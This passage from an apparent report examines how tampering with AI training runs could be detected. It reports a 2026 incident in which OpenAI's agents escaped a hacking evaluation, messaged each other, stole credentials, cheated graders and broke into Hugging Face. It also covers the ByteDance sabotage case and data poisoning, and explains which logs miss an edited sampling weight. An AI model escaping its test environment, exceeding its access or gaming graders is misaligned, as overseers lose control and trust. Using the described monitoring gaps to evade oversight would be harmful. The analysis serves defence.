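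A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the package at 12:06, 26 minutes after publication, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The infected Docker images remained available until 14:20. Detection was fast measured from publication, but the intruder had already had free access to LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days.

### The delays compared

The table gives the time from the first known alteration to the first report that identified it. For the October attack on LiteLLM, the first known alteration is the change to the release pipeline, made about an hour before publication.

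| Incident | First access | First altered artefact | Detection | Access to detection | Alteration to detection | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | January 2019 or earlier | October 2019 (test code) | 12 December 2020 | at least 22 months | about 14 months | A customer, after an alert about an unknown phone |
| Codecov | unknown | 31 January 2021 | 1 April 2021 | at least 60 days | 60 days | A customer, by comparing a hash |
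| XZ Utils | by 30 December 2022 | 23 February 2024 | 28 March 2024 | about 15 months | 34 days | A user, after slow logins |
| LiteLLM, March | probably 19 to 24 March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 5 days or less | 1 hour 19 minutes | A user, after a crash |
| LiteLLM, October | 10 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 11 days | 1 to 2 hours | An outside researcher |

The producer did not discover the compromise in any of these five cases, whereas victims in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were the first to detect about half of their intrusions. This is weak evidence that producers are unusually bad at detecting altered builds. The five cases are famous ones rather than a representative sample, and an altered build that a company catches before release may never become public.

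Detection has sped up less than the table suggests. Both LiteLLM payloads stole credentials, and the one in March began as soon as Python started. That exposed them on thousands of machines, to a public that includes security firms with a commercial interest in finding attacks first. XZ Utils was also public, with open source code, but its backdoor lasted a month because it did almost nothing until the attacker connected. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the infected versions of Orion, but hardly anyone takes apart a signed commercial product to inspect it. Tampering is found sooner when more people inspect the software, and they can be far fewer than the people who use it.

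Luck played a large part as well. Freund was measuring performance and FutureSearch's engineer was repairing a crashed computer when they noticed side effects that a more careful attacker could have avoided. Jia Tan had already fixed one of these side effects. The SolarWinds intruders made few mistakes in the build itself, but they later gave themselves away inside a company whose business is investigating intrusions.

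Signatures failed to reveal tampering whenever the altered code went through the legitimate release process. SolarWinds' system signed what its build server produced, and Jia Tan was an authorised signer. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline published a package built from somebody else's repository. A signature authenticates the output of the last production step but doesn't show which source code went in at the first. The alterations to Codecov's script and to LiteLLM in March bypassed the normal process, so the altered files didn't match an independent copy or record. Provenance records, which are signed statements of what went into a file and which machine made it, are meant to extend that kind of comparison to the whole process.

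### What carries over to private training code

The software that trains a large model resembles Orion's build server more than a public package. An attacker who can alter the container image that the cluster runs can leave the repository clean, so colleagues who review the code will wrongly conclude that the software hasn't been tampered with, as SolarWinds' engineers did.

Most of the kinds of people who made the discoveries in the table would not be in a position to discover tampering with an AI training run. Customers don't download a developer's private training code, so they can't compare its hash, and security firms don't scan it. SolarWinds didn't notice the alterations to its own build for about 14 months, while many customers ran the altered software. That is long enough for four consecutive 90-day training runs. One case can't establish a typical delay, though. Unlike SolarWinds,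 training teams watch a run's speed and prediction error step by step, so they might notice an unexplained slowdown, like the one Freund found, sooner.

Network traffic would help less in detecting tampering with AI training. The Justice Department became suspicious when a server contacted an unfamiliar address, and SolarWinds does not count customers whose servers had no internet access as possible victims, because the backdoor could not contact its operators. Tampering with training needs no such connection, so it can do damage even on a fully isolated cluster.

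Training code also depends on public packages, so it is exposed to compromises like LiteLLM's. PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, a waiting period before installing a new version that gives others time to find any malware. Waiting one day would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. A one-day wait would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, because the first infected release was 33 days old when Freund found it, and no practical waiting period would have covered SolarWinds. Pinning protected LiteLLM's official image from the new version, but an image built and pinned during those two and a half hours would have kept the malicious package, and a training run might then have used it for months after PyPI removed it.

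Some of the remedies would be easy to apply to AI training. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three. A training team could do this for its container images at little cost compared with the run, provided that identical inputs produce identical files. An even cheaper measure, suggested by the Codecov breach, is to store the reference hash where a person who can change the file cannot change the hash, and to automate the comparison so that it happens every time. Until 1 April 2021, Codecov had in effect relied on customers to think of making that comparison themselves.

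The XZ case shows why it matters who investigates an anomaly. In a small training team, the engineer who wrote a component usually explains its odd behaviour, and colleagues have good reason to accept the explanation. If that engineer tampered with the component, or an intruder is using the engineer's account, reports of the odd behaviour go to the attacker. A second person would need to reproduce the anomaly and check the fix independently, but a team in the middle of an expensive run may not want to take the time.

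Stolen credentials make it even harder to work out when an attack began. If a malicious package steals a key from an engineer's laptop, an attacker might use it months later to open the storage that holds a run's checkpoints, with no new break-in to detect. In the October attack, the malicious release came 147 days after the key leaked. An investigator with 90 days of logs would have seen the attacker use a valid key, but not the leak itself.

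## Recorded cases inside AI companies

Much less is publicly known about tampering inside AI companies than about compromised build systems. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging model training, but press accounts don't explain how the company noticed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Both companies published detailed timelines, but the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than corrupt a model.

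### What ByteDance confirmed and what it alleges

Rumours about the intern spread on Chinese social media in October 2024, and ByteDance responded on 19 October. According to Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, the company confirmed that he had used malicious code to disrupt a training task in his team, which worked on commercial technology. It had dismissed him in August and informed industry partners and his university. ByteDance called the rumoured losses of tens of millions of US dollars an exaggeration but gave no figure of its own.

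The company then sued him, alleging that he tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was dissatisfied with the allocation of resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, reports that a Beijing district court accepted the case. English-language coverage seems to have ended without mentioning a judgment, so the dates and the motive remain ByteDance's allegations.

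Anonymous posts made more specific claims. According to one account, which Lv repeats as a rumour, the intern used malware connected with Hugging Face to insert broken code. Other posts claimed that he had changed random seeds and optimizers, and that he had attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault. ByteDance's statement, as Lv reports it, confirms none of these claims.

The accounts also differ on what the intern damaged. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, while an employee told Lv that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, was unaffected. Lv also reports the company's statement that the incident had no impact on the project, which is hard to reconcile with a claim for 8 million yuan in damages. TechNode more plausibly reports that the interference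 affected a research project but not official projects or other business operations.

None of these accounts gives the date ByteDance first noticed a problem. If the first alteration came in June and the dismissal in August, they were 32 to 91 days apart. The employee who spoke to Lv dated the incident to the end of June, which would make the gap one to two months. ByteDance had presumably identified the intern by the time it dismissed him, so attribution took at most that long. Colleagues may have noticed that something was wrong much earlier.

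### Why sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault

The claims about seeds and optimizers are unconfirmed, but such tampering would be an effective way to waste a team's time. A random seed is the number that determines a program's pseudo-random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. Runs with different seeds give slightly different results even when everything else is identical, so someone who secretly changes the seed can stop colleagues from reproducing a result without making any single run look broken.

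The optimizer is the algorithm that turns the model's measured errors into changes to its weights. If someone introduces a subtle error into it, the model learns slowly or ends up worse than expected. Poor settings and ideas that don't work have the same effect, and research teams see both all the time, so a disappointing result gives them little reason to suspect a colleague.

Suppose the sabotage lowers a test score by one standard deviation of the usual variation between seeds. To have an 80% chance of confirming the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 17 runs with the suspect code and 17 with clean code. A team that works with small models might manage that, but that many full-length runs would be infeasible. The team would also need to suspect the code already and have a clean copy of it.

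Intermittent sabotage would be even harder to identify. If a run fails one day and succeeds the next, engineers will tend to blame a faulty chip or a network problem. If the accused did attend the troubleshooting meetings, he would also have heard each theory about the cause and could have removed the relevant change before anyone tested for it. Jia Tan, the maintainer who answered the bug reports in the XZ Utils case, had a similar advantage.

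The accused was also an unlikely suspect, because colleagues tend to trust someone who produces strong research. In December 2024, days after news of the suit, Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reported that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had honoured an image generation paper on which he was first author. ByteDance's commercial technology department had published the paper with Peking University.

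An industry source told Lv that ByteDance lacked permission isolation, a control that limits what each account can change. The source thought real-time monitoring could detect abuse of permissions, but would be expensive and require considerable coordination between departments. Such monitoring might not have helped here, because an intern who edits his own team's training code may be using his permissions as intended.

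### The OpenAI and Hugging Face timeline

The 2026 incident began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents left their test environment, obtained credentials and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. The table combines OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's account. The "package server" is an internal OpenAI machine that supplies software to the agents' test environments.

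| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package server, the earliest that OpenAI has confirmed | – |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message there for other agents | 22 |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices messages and disallowed internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue | 32 |
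| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the server fails late on 4 July | 8 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access, a day after evaluations resume | 3 |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 3 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it | 3 |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the evaluation | 3 |
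| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | 1 |

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack, beginning before the break-in. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. For the first two days, the agents worked from other companies' infrastructure. Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face.

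OpenAI's own dwell time depends heavily on the starting point. The alert on 19 July came 90 days after the first confirmed file, 54 days after the agents first got internet access through the package server, and six days after they again obtained administrator credentials for it. All three figures are defensible because OpenAI had given the agents access to the server, as if they were insiders, so there was no single break-in to count from.

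### Three signals that did not stop the agents

OpenAI staff saw part of the problem three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. An internal team made one of these observations in late May, about 46 days beforehand. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not name that team or explain what it did with the information.

On 27 June, 14 days before the intrusion, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders correctly traced the scan to the hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision, but the alert probably looked harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. A research team can similarly dismiss a ruined experiment because it expects some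 experiments to fail.

The outage gave OpenAI another chance, six days before the intrusion. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and altered settings on the package server, which meant someone had gained full control of it. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and had a rebuilt version running within hours. But the response leaders did not recognise the message exchange or its importance, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier. They treated the incident as a compromised server and let the same evaluations resume on 7 July.

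Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs as missed or not acted on. OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", a stronger statement than it made in the technical report it published the same day.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but researchers already knew about the incident when they improved the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour. Responders would also have needed to handle an earlier alert better than they handled the one on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is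 false. The June alert was genuine, so a rule like this might have changed the decision if the alert had been rated severe enough.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of Hugging Face's security layers also detected something, including the system that gathers alerts from across the company. But nobody connected the alerts or raised their severity while the attack was spreading.

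Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the compromise to the correlation of signals by an AI system, which sorted through the company's telemetry and linked the relevant events. This is compatible with the preceding account if the alerts were connected late. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and the last recovered action was about 58 hours later, on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

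This was quick compared with Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days. But by noze's daily counts, 91% of the roughly 12,700 actions that investigators recovered from 11 to 13 July took place on Saturday and Sunday, which left little to prevent by Monday. Dwell time in days is a weaker indicator of damage when an intruder works that fast.

The reconstruction was unusually complete, partly because of luck. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had been using, and matched them to the company's records. Without the agents' logs, investigators would have had only Hugging Face's logs, where much of the agents' traffic was encoded. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that the rest became readable once investigators worked out the encoding.

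Investigators tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but those models refused to process real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours work that they say usually takes days.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but only because OpenAI, a customer, wanted to know whether its data was safe. By then, OpenAI had twice investigated its agents for breaking into its own package server. It apparently did not consider that they might have broken into Hugging Face too.

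The alert about OpenAI's internal systems came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents obtained hundreds more credentials, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

The connection emerged on 20 July, seven days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own evidence. Neither company could identify the source from its own records alone.

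A company that discovers tampering in a training run could have the same difficulty if the change came through a data vendor or hosting service. The company would have the altered file, but the supplier would have the logs showing who changed it.

### How Hugging Face checked for alterations

Other developers build on the models and datasets Hugging Face hosts, so tampering with its systems could affect their training runs. In its first disclosure, three days after it cut off access, the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The later report explained some of the checks.

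Investigators first reviewed the source code for unauthorised changes, because the agents had obtained credentials with permission to edit it. According to noze, they found no unauthorised commits (recorded changes to the code), branches or changes to automated workflows. OpenAI says, however, that the agents modified a private repository, proposed the change as a draft and triggered an automated job, although nobody merged the change and the branch was later deleted. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face meant that no unauthorised change remained or reached its products. Dubach says more narrowly that nothing unauthorised shipped.

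The agents had triggered an automated job, and the SolarWinds attack had shown that published software can be compromised even when its source repository is clean. Hugging Face therefore compared the hashes of its published images and packages with the expected values, and they matched. This is strong evidence that the images and packages were not altered, as long as the agents could not also change the expected values. noze and Dubach don't say where Hugging Face kept those values.

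The agents had read an internal database, but Hugging Face found no writes to it from the machines it examined. It also used network flow logs, which record how much data moved between which machines, to rule out a bulk download. These logs are much more useful for detecting theft than alteration.

Checking the hosted models and datasets is harder because users constantly make legitimate changes to them. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the hacking test. But OpenAI's timeline includes an earlier episode, on 26 May, outside the period that Hugging Face reconstructed. Agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and added a file to a repository associated with one user's account. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

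The May episode shows that an investigation starting from the first known break-in can miss earlier changes made with valid credentials. A finding of "no evidence of tampering" therefore depends on which records the investigators searched and over what period.

### Effects on OpenAI's own development

In one case, the agents tampered with OpenAI's development infrastructure in a way that closely resembled the build-system attacks. From 9 July, an agent tried to replace a container image used in the evaluation, and it placed its own version in the package server's cache under the trusted name. Any job that then requested the image by name could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any job had fetched or run it.

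OpenAI does not say when it discovered the substitution. If the investigation that began on 19 July uncovered it, the altered image had gone unnoticed for at least ten days. Requesting the image by its hash rather than its name would have exposed the substitution immediately, because the altered image's hash would not have matched.

OpenAI's two accounts of the incident show that unwanted behaviour during training changed what the research model learned, but they do not state whether agents altered the training code, the stored training data or the saved weights. The first messages between agents appeared in reinforcement learning runs, where the software rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In one training task, an agent gained access to a program that it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received the reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

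OpenAI's researchers reviewed a run that had contributed to the model and found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. An agent that copies an answer corrupts the reward, which determines how the weights change, even though the agent has not edited the training code. This falls somewhere between tampering and an ordinary flaw in the training tasks, since the developers had set up the tasks and rewards themselves.

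The trend was in OpenAI's records before the intrusion, but its researchers measured it only afterward. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs, but it does not say whether these included the runs behind this model.

The agents made little effort to hide from people. They sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but mainly to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The agents' activity also crashed a server. A person quietly changing a few lines of training code would leave much less to notice, and so could go undetected for longer than the 54 days between the agents' first internet access through the server and the decisive alert.

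Finding every affected model took longer than stopping the evaluation. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that the earlier search had missed. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

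Outsiders have checked parts of this account. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. So their review did not cover the May and June training runs, in which the behaviour developed.

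## What ordinary security monitoring misses on a training cluster

Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the July 2026 intrusion, although nobody connected the alerts in time. The tools had plenty to detect because the agents stole credentials, ran attack commands and moved from machine to machine. Someone who tampers with a training run through an account authorized to change it may do none of these things.

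### What the logs record

Companies mostly monitor their networks through five sources of telemetry, the stream of events that security tools collect. An endpoint agent, a program on each computer, records which processes start, which process started each one, and what files and network connections they open. Network sensors record which machines exchange data, when, and how much, but can rarely read the content because most traffic is encrypted.

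Identity logs record each login, with the account, the device, the address and the result of any second check, such as a phone code. Cloud audit logs record requests to the cloud provider, for example to start a machine or change someone's permissions. Providers generally log administrative requests by default, but they record reads and writes of individual stored files only if the customer turns this on. A training cluster reads so many files that the customer may decide logging them all isn't worth the cost. Source-control logs record each code change engineers submit, including the exact lines, the author and the approver.

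Security software turns these events into alerts mainly by matching them against rules that describe patterns typical of attacks, or by comparing them with a baseline of what a machine or account normally does. Analysts then look for related alerts.

Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) describes three compromises of software that companies run around AI models. In one, attackers broke into a gateway, a server that runs LiteLLM on behalf of a company's other applications. A gateway has little reason to open a command shell, so Microsoft's rule flags a gateway process that starts a shell, a download tool or Python with a command that mentions passwords or other secrets. Microsoft advises treating a match as more reliable if the activity also includes traffic to unfamiliar outside addresses.

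The rule works because a gateway does only a few things. On a training cluster, the job scheduler starts shells and Python programs all day, so an unexpected Python process is much harder to define. Microsoft also looks for commands that unlock low-level processor settings, which cryptocurrency miners use to mine faster. It considers these commands unusual on most production servers unless somebody has approved low-level performance testing, but engineers trying to speed up a training run may well do such testing.

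Microsoft sells the monitoring product it describes, and monitoring produced useful evidence in each of its three cases. The attackers stole credentials in all three and installed cryptocurrency miners in two, but none is known to have altered a model.

### One edited number

In a hypothetical training run with two trillion tokens left, the configuration file gives each dataset a sampling weight, the share of the training text that comes from it. An authorised engineer's account raises the weight of a collection of programming forum posts from 0.4% to 2%, with the explanation "more forum code after weak debugging scores". A colleague approves the change, and the run restarts from its latest checkpoint with the new configuration.

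The model will now train on 40 billion tokens of forum posts instead of 8 billion. If somebody has planted poisoned posts in the collection, the model will train on them about five times as often, which could matter even if there are few of them. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Repeating 50 documents five times may not work as well as using 250 different ones, but the attacker needs no new access to try it.

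| Log | What it would hold | The ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A login from the engineer's usual laptop, with a valid password and phone code | The engineer is at work |
| Source control | One changed line, with its author, explanation and approver | The team is adjusting its data mix |
| Cloud audit | The scheduler's account stops a job and starts it again | Runs restart often |
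| Endpoint agent | The usual launcher starts the usual Python program | A job has begun |
| Network sensor | More traffic from the storage that holds the forum posts, and less from the rest | Traffic varies from day to day |

Only the source-control log contains the number, recorded as an old value and a new value alongside the account name. An investigator who already suspected this change would have nearly everything needed to trace it. But no rule can establish that 2% is malicious and 0.4% is not, because the team is still experimenting to find the right value. The other logs could confirm that the change took effect if someone correlates them. For example, the cloud entry names the scheduler's account, so an investigator would have to match it to the engineer by job number or time.

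Even this record could be missing if the engineer worked slightly differently. Many training programs accept command-line settings that override the configuration file. An override would leave no entry in the source-control log, and the endpoint agent might then hold the only copy of the new weight, which could be incomplete. In one of Microsoft's investigations, the telemetry had cut off part of the attackers' command lines, so the investigators had to reconstruct what the code did from the order of events and the files it changed.

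The example is deliberately hard. An intruder who had stolen the engineer's password might log in from an unfamiliar device or at an unusual hour, which could show up in the identity log. An insider would not make that mistake, nor would an intruder who controlled the engineer's laptop.

### Valid accounts and valid processes

Conventional monitoring is best at noticing people and programs that don't belong, and attackers have responded by using legitimate ones. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), which covers a September report by Google's threat researchers, describes a group that broke into an organisation's cloud and used AI agents to collect thousands of credentials elsewhere in under six hours. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. Infosecurity Magazine reports another case, in which malware took access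 tokens from the memory of automated build jobs, allowing the attackers to publish altered packages that passed automated trust checks.

Theft of computing power tends to show up later in the accounts. In April 2026, someone used an exposed GitHub token to start powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the fraudulent cloud bills from such attacks in the hundreds of thousands. But the edited sampling weight would not raise the bill, because the run would use the same chips for the same time.

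A legitimate process can also hide hostile code. In the second of Microsoft's cases, attackers compromised RAGFlow, a program that lets language models search a company's documents. They changed its startup files to load hidden code that copied the keys for AI services whenever somebody entered them. Endpoint telemetry was not enough to identify which vulnerability had let them run code, because all the parts of the program that might have contained it ran in the same server process.

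The program that selects examples, feeds them to the model and updates the weights runs for weeks. A changed function inside it would not start a new process for an endpoint agent to record. The agent might record that a source file had changed, which would be a good reason to investigate on a web server, but engineers change training code constantly.

An attacker who poisons the training data may leave no suspicious code to detect. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a modified program, whereas poisoned examples become part of what the model has learned. Inspecting the examples may not help either. In Phantom Transfer, an experiment they cite, a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

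### Out of sight on the chips

An endpoint agent runs on the host's main processor and depends on the operating system for most of what it records. The weights and the text being processed are in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the training. The operating system can show that a program sent work to a GPU, but not what the work meant. GPUs in the same machine exchange results over dedicated links. Between machines, the network hardware usually copies data straight from one memory to another, bypassing the part of the operating system where the agent would record it.

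A sensor in the network switches could still measure the volume of this traffic, but that would be of little use here, because the GPUs exchange the same amount of data whether the latest training examples came from forum posts or an encyclopaedia.

GPUs also report their own condition. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings from NVIDIA chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, to recognise whether a chip is training a model. It takes them once a second with no measurable slowdown. The paper stresses that the readings reveal no code, weights or training data, which is good for privacy but means they can't reveal a changed dataset either. The edited sampling weight changes which text passes through the model but not the size of each calculation.

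Some detectors are designed in a way that would make them classify a sabotaged run as healthy. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) tests an anomaly detector on GPU readings, treating sustained training as normal and repeated large transfers out of GPU memory as an anomaly. The normal example is a program that multiplies large matrices at full load for five minutes, which is much the same as what a training run on poisoned data does.

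More detailed measurements can slow training severely. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for finding inefficient code, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to running time, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Even at the lower figure, a 90-day run would take more than three years. Engineers could profile only a few steps, but they would learn how the code uses the chip, not whether the data mix is what the team intended.

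The counter readings may be false. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) notes that software under the operator's control reads the counters. The paper considers an outside inspector who doesn't trust the company, but an intruder with administrator rights on the machine would have the same power over the readings. An operator can also disguise the work without falsifying the readings. One evasion strategy cut the detection rate of a counter-based classifier to 42.6%.

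The paper proposes that inspectors use their own probe on a GPU's power supply, and tests this on 1,610 recordings from 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) go further and assume that both the host and the GPU may be untrustworthy. They explore whether the timing of computations and the use of memory can still show that a chip is busy. These methods could expose a secret training run, but they would add little when the chips are known to be training and the question is what the model is learning.

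### The price of watching every machine

Operators also have a performance reason to keep security software off the training machines. Usually, all the chips must finish a step before any of them starts the next, so one slow machine delays the rest. If an endpoint agent briefly stalls each of a run's 1,000 machines in 0.1% of steps, and the stalls are independent, at least one machine will stall in about 63% of steps, which could slow most of the run.

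Security and performance have long been in tension in supercomputing. In 2022, Yang Guo, a computer scientist at the US standards agency NIST, said that many vendors were reluctant to make security changes that hurt performance, according to Dark Reading's *Security Is a Second-Class Citizen in High-Performance Computing*. In May 2026, NIST published what it describes as "performance-conscious" guidance, which adapts 60 standard security controls to high-performance computing systems (NIST, 2026).

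Guo (2024) divides a high-performance computing system into four zones, for access, management, computing and data storage, and notes that they face different threats and may need different guidance. Monitoring can be much heavier where people log in, where the scheduler runs and where the data is kept than on the training machines, since a short delay in those places doesn't slow every training step. The edited sampling weight would pass through the access and management zones before it reached a GPU. An endpoint agent on every training machine would therefore add little to detecting that edit, though it might well catch an intruder who moved from one of those machines to another.

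### Nothing stable to compare with

A baseline is useful only if normal activity stays fairly constant. *No Second Run* describes training software that changed version more than once a day on average. A detector that learned from this history would treat new code as normal, and one that ignored it would raise an alert at every release, so neither would distinguish a hostile version from the others.

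Security tools often protect important files by storing a hash of each one and raising an alert if it changes. This does not work for weights during training, because they are supposed to change at every step and nobody knows the correct hash in advance. A team can record the hash of a saved checkpoint. This would reveal whether someone later replaced the file, but not whether the training up to that point was sound.

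Some files that look like data can also run code. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, long saved checkpoints in a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. Some datasets come with loading scripts that run in much the same way. An endpoint agent may record only that the training program opened a checkpoint, as it does at every restart. Newer formats store only numbers, and recent versions of PyTorch block arbitrary instructions in checkpoints by default. These changes close off one way of getting code onto the cluster, but they don't prevent someone from altering the numbers in a checkpoint.

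Malware can hide in the folders that development tools use. A malicious program that Google calls DUSTMAKER puts files in the hidden folders of AI coding assistants. SiliconANGLE reports that the assistants' software reads these as ordinary developer files, and Infosecurity Magazine adds that this helps the malware avoid detection. Research teams that try many assistants will have a lot of these folders, and few people will know what each file is for.

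AI assistants have also increased the number of changes that people have to check. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from major technology companies that AI generated 25% to 30% of their new code. That share has since risen. They also cite the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who said that AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's researchers think that faster development has probably led people to check outside packages less closely. The same is probably true of edits to configuration files.

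Agents make attribution harder too. If several agents submit changes through one shared account, the identity log can't show which of them made an edit or who asked for it. An agent might have raised the sampling weight because an engineer told it to, because hidden instructions in a file misled it, or because it judged that this would improve the debugging scores. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need a record of the agent's instructions and actions, which standard endpoint monitoring software doesn't collect.

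### What ordinary monitoring still catches

Ordinary monitoring remains useful against the many attackers who would have to break in before they could tamper with anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that attackers mostly used familiar methods against the software around frontier models and had not made a breakthrough against the models' core security. The group that compromised Trivy and LiteLLM in March worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to profit from the credentials it had stolen.

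Identity monitoring has a good chance of catching an attacker who uses an automated build job's token. Engineers' habits vary, but the token should be used for the same few tasks from the same few machines, so an alert is meaningful if it is suddenly used to open the storage that holds a run's checkpoints. Monitoring works less well if the attacker uses the token from inside the build job itself.

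Source control is most useful when nobody can bypass it. If the scheduler accepts only configurations that a second person has approved in the repository, a command-line override becomes a clear violation rather than a routine convenience. The scheduler would still accept the edited sampling weight, because it had been approved, but there would be a complete record of the change.

AI reviewers could make that approval more demanding. The May report by Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a flaw in an administration tool that let attackers who already had a password skip the second login check. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the check's purpose. Conventional scanners look for crashes and dangerous handling of data, so they can miss flaws like this. Language models are better at comparing what the developer seems to have intended with what the code does. A model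 could also check whether weak debugging scores justify five times as many forum posts in the data mix. But judging a data mix is a different skill from finding a login flaw, and Google's example isn't evidence that models do it well.

Attackers have started to interfere with AI reviewers as well. SiliconANGLE reports that some malware Google examined contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI scanner would refuse to process the file and miss the malicious code below them. A monitoring system should therefore treat a refusal as a reason to investigate the file rather than skip it.

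A training team can compare its installed packages with the versions that public registries have withdrawn. A package's apparent origin doesn't guarantee that it is safe, however. SecurityBrief US reports that the group behind the March attacks used compromised developer accounts and altered workflows.

Outbound traffic may be the easiest of these to control, because a training job needs to contact few outside addresses once its data and software are in place. Microsoft recommends blocking every outgoing connection that isn't on an approved list and logging the domain names machines try to look up. In the RAGFlow case, the server contacted an attacker's test address several days before the attackers ran code on it. An alert then could have prompted a response before the real damage began.

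The same investigations show the limits of this approach. The intruder in the LiteLLM gateway tried three tools for sending data out, in case the network blocked one. In the third case, attackers took over Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows, and saved stolen data in Kestra's own storage, where it looked more like normal output. The edited sampling weight would produce no unusual outbound traffic.

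### One malicious change in 100,000

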